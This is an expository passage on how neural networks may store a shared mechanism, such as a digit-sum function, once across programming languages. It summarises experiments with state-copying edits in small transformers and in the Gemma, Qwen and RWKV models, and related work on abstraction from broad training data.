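Christensen and colleagues extend this to sources that share a mechanism, as Java and Python programs share the digit sum. A network that stores the mechanism once, instead of once for each of K sources, saves K − 1 copies and makes the same predictions. In their example, 20 sources share a mechanism that takes 10 dimensions, and each source needs 5 more for what is specific to it. Separate copies take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, whereas a shared mechanism takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, which saves 19 copies of 10 dimensions, or 190 in total.

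The calculation resembles the one for defining a function in a program, but it doesn't count references. It counts dimensions in the activations and ignores the weights that connect the shared mechanism to each source. It may also overstate the saving, because only one source is usually active, so separate copies of the mechanism could overlap in superposition without much interference.

### Small transformers with known sources

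To see whether such data can produce reusable states, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial version of programming. Each sequence had one of three "functions" and one of eight "languages". The function determined the pattern of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. In one function, for example, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two modulo 3, so 2 and 2 were followed by 1. The language determined how the symbols were written, using tokens common to all languages 80% of the time and its own tokens otherwise. Every language also inserted runs of blanks, which served as the suffix.

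One kind of transformer could attend to only eight positions, including the current one, while the other could attend to the whole sequence. Both came within about 0.001 bits of the best possible loss. In the composition test, the researchers gave the transformers a sequence that left both function and language unclear, then hid the sequence and added edits for function and language at four blanks.

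| | Eight-position attention | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Composition test passed | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Average belief in the target function after composition | 0.95 | 0.33 |

A belief of 0.33 is chance level for three functions. The full-attention network did just as badly when it had read a sequence with the correct function and language and then lost access to it, passing 0.08 of the tests. It had carried almost no information from the sequence to the blanks, so there was almost nothing for the edits to act on.

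Despite this failure, the full-attention network may still have a shared representation of the functions. It can read earlier symbols at any point and may represent the function there. The network with short attention has to pass the information along before the symbols leave its attention window. Two networks can therefore predict equally well but store a task in different places.

The networks also differed in depth, with eight layers for short attention and four for full attention. The comparison varies the networks' attention span but not how much the languages have in common, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shared mechanisms. It shows that next-token prediction on this kind of data can produce reusable states, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may have acquired theirs for other reasons.

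### Learning in one language and writing in another

Christensen and colleagues also made edits from example programs instead of descriptions of functions. They showed a model one program, copied the resulting suffix state into a prompt without an example, and only then named the language to write in. The four functions they used had invented names. "Vantril", for example, counts the distinct digits in a number, and "kanex" adds the number of digits to their sum, so the vantril of 2,334 is 3 and its kanex is 16.

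They copied a state only if the model could already write the program in the target language after losing access to the example. For RWKV-7, which has no attention to block, they required only that it could write the program. The table totals the results for the four functions, with 90 language pairs per function.

| Model | Usable pairs, out of 360 | Correct after copying the state |
|---|---|---|
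| Gemma 4, 31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 | 307 | 307 (100%) |

None of the models produced a correct program when the copied state was left out or replaced with random noise. The success rates are high partly because of how the pairs were selected. For Qwen, fewer than half of the pairs were usable, so the result provides little evidence about the rest of the pairs.

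What a model learns through changes to its weights can also transfer between programming languages. Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) several models on one invented function at a time, using nine Python examples. The capable models could then write each function in more than one other language, but not always in all nine languages. Pythia learned the functions only in Python. One function, "vantril", counts distinct digits. A capable model can probably already do this, so the training may have taught it only a new name for a computation it already had. If so, the model could use that name in all the languages.

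### What the state keeps from its source

The state for a strategy depends partly on the programming language the state came from. Haskell has no ordinary loops, so Haskell programmers often express iteration by combining the items of a list one after another. When Christensen and colleagues applied an iteration edit taken from Haskell and asked Gemma for Java, Gemma wrote valid Java that combined the digits in this way. It wrote an ordinary loop when asked in words for iteration in Java. In another trial, an iteration edit from Haskell made Gemma write a recursive Java function, meaning one that calls itself.

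To allow for this, Christensen and colleagues add a correction that depends on both strategy and language, so the part for strategy becomes Z_S(s) + δ(s, λ). If every combination needed a large correction, the model would again have to store something for each one, and the sum would lose its advantage. For strategy, edits from the target language worked better than averages over other languages, which suggests that the correction matters.

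Averaging can also remove an essential part of a function, so an average over more contexts can look more abstract but represent the wrong function. Given the average of the kanex states from different languages, the larger Gemma model wrote only the familiar part of kanex, a plain digit sum, in all ten target languages. It left out the extra step of adding the number of digits. States from single programs gave the correct kanex program in 42 of 50 cases.

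A copied state could also work because it contains the example program itself. To test this, the researchers asked the model for a program in the same language as the example and counted how many of 40 attempts copied the example exactly. "Hidden" means the model had read the example but could no longer attend to it.

| Model | Exact copies, example visible | Exact copies, example hidden | Correct programs, example hidden |
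|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 39 | 0 | 31 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 | 0 | 18 |

The results were almost the same when the researchers copied the state into a prompt without the example. These models therefore seem to keep enough to write a correct program but not the exact text. However, the test is strict, since renaming one variable makes a program count as different. RWKV-7 was an exception, because 35 of its 40 programs were exact copies even after the transfer. Its transferred state can therefore contain a nearly complete record of the example. The model can still write the program in other languages from this state, so transfer to a new language doesn't prove that a model has discarded the details of the old one.

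### The effect of broader training

A network that sees a function in only one language gains nothing by separating the function from the language. Johnston and Fusi found a similar effect of variety with artificial data. Their inputs depended on five hidden variables, like colour and shape in the berry example, scrambled so that rules learned for some inputs didn't transfer to others. They trained networks to sort these inputs into two categories, with a different rule for each task. With one task, the network's activations collapsed onto a line that showed only the answer. An abstract representation began to appear with two tasks, and was complete when there were at least as many tasks as hidden variables. A network trained on many tasks that depend on the same variables can use one representation of those variables for all the tasks.

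In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that an abstract representation requires broad data as well as depth. Suppose a network has a fixed number of yes-or-no features for describing animals on Earth. If its data expand to include animals from many planets, it needs features for the larger differences between them, and it may have to drop the feature that separates whales from dolphins to make room.

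They turn this into a procedure with three steps. One first adds a broad new feature that is present half the time and unrelated to the old ones. Next, one makes typical objects, which have no features, more common, so that the average description doesn't get longer. Finally, one removes the most detailed feature. Repeating these steps leads to the same distribution whatever the original data were. In this distribution, the probability of an object is nearly proportional to

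e^(−g·m),

where m is the position of the most detailed feature the object has, counting from the broadest, and g sets how quickly detail becomes rare. With three features, for example, an object that has only the third is as probable as one that has all three.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained autoencoders and deep belief networks, an older kind of layered network that learns to generate data like its training examples. The deep layers came closer to the predicted distribution as the data became broader and the networks became deeper.

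Their account of abstraction differs from the one behind the coding experiments. It concerns how often combinations of features occur, regardless of what the features mean, so it can't show whether a model can reuse a digit sum in another programming language. It also assumes that each new feature is unrelated to the old ones, whereas a new programming language has much in common with those the model already knows. Their networks become more abstract by losing detail when space runs out, but storing a shared mechanism once saves space without losing detail. Broad data could encourage both kinds of abstraction, though training on more languages doesn't have to make a model forget how they differ.

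### Comparison with a callable function

In some ways, the state for digit sum resembles a function that a programmer can call. It works in different languages, as one function works in different programs, and it combines with a choice of language as a function combines with an argument. An edit such as "square each digit first" turns one function into another. Programmers also write functions that take other functions as arguments, such as the "map" function that DreamCoder extracted.

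But calling a function runs it, while adding the digit sum state makes the model write a program rather than add up the digits of 234. The state is more like a function's name than its definition, because it determines which program the model writes, while the knowledge of how to write it, such as how to write a loop in Java, is in the weights.

An edit also has no interface that specifies what it will do. Someone who calls Parnas's CHAR knows which three numbers to supply and what to expect back. With an edit, researchers have to find out by experiment where to apply it and how strong to make it, and the answers differ between models. No specification defines what the averaged kanex state should produce, so when it produces a digit sum, the result is wrong only because the researchers intended a different function.

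The experiments also don't prove that a model stores each computation only once. Its programming languages could share a state that leads to separate routines in the weights, just as ten programs can each contain their own function called "digit_sum". Disabling the weights a model needs to write digit sums in Java could test this. If the model stores the computation once, it should also fail to write digit sums in Python and Rust, but still be able to write other Java programs.
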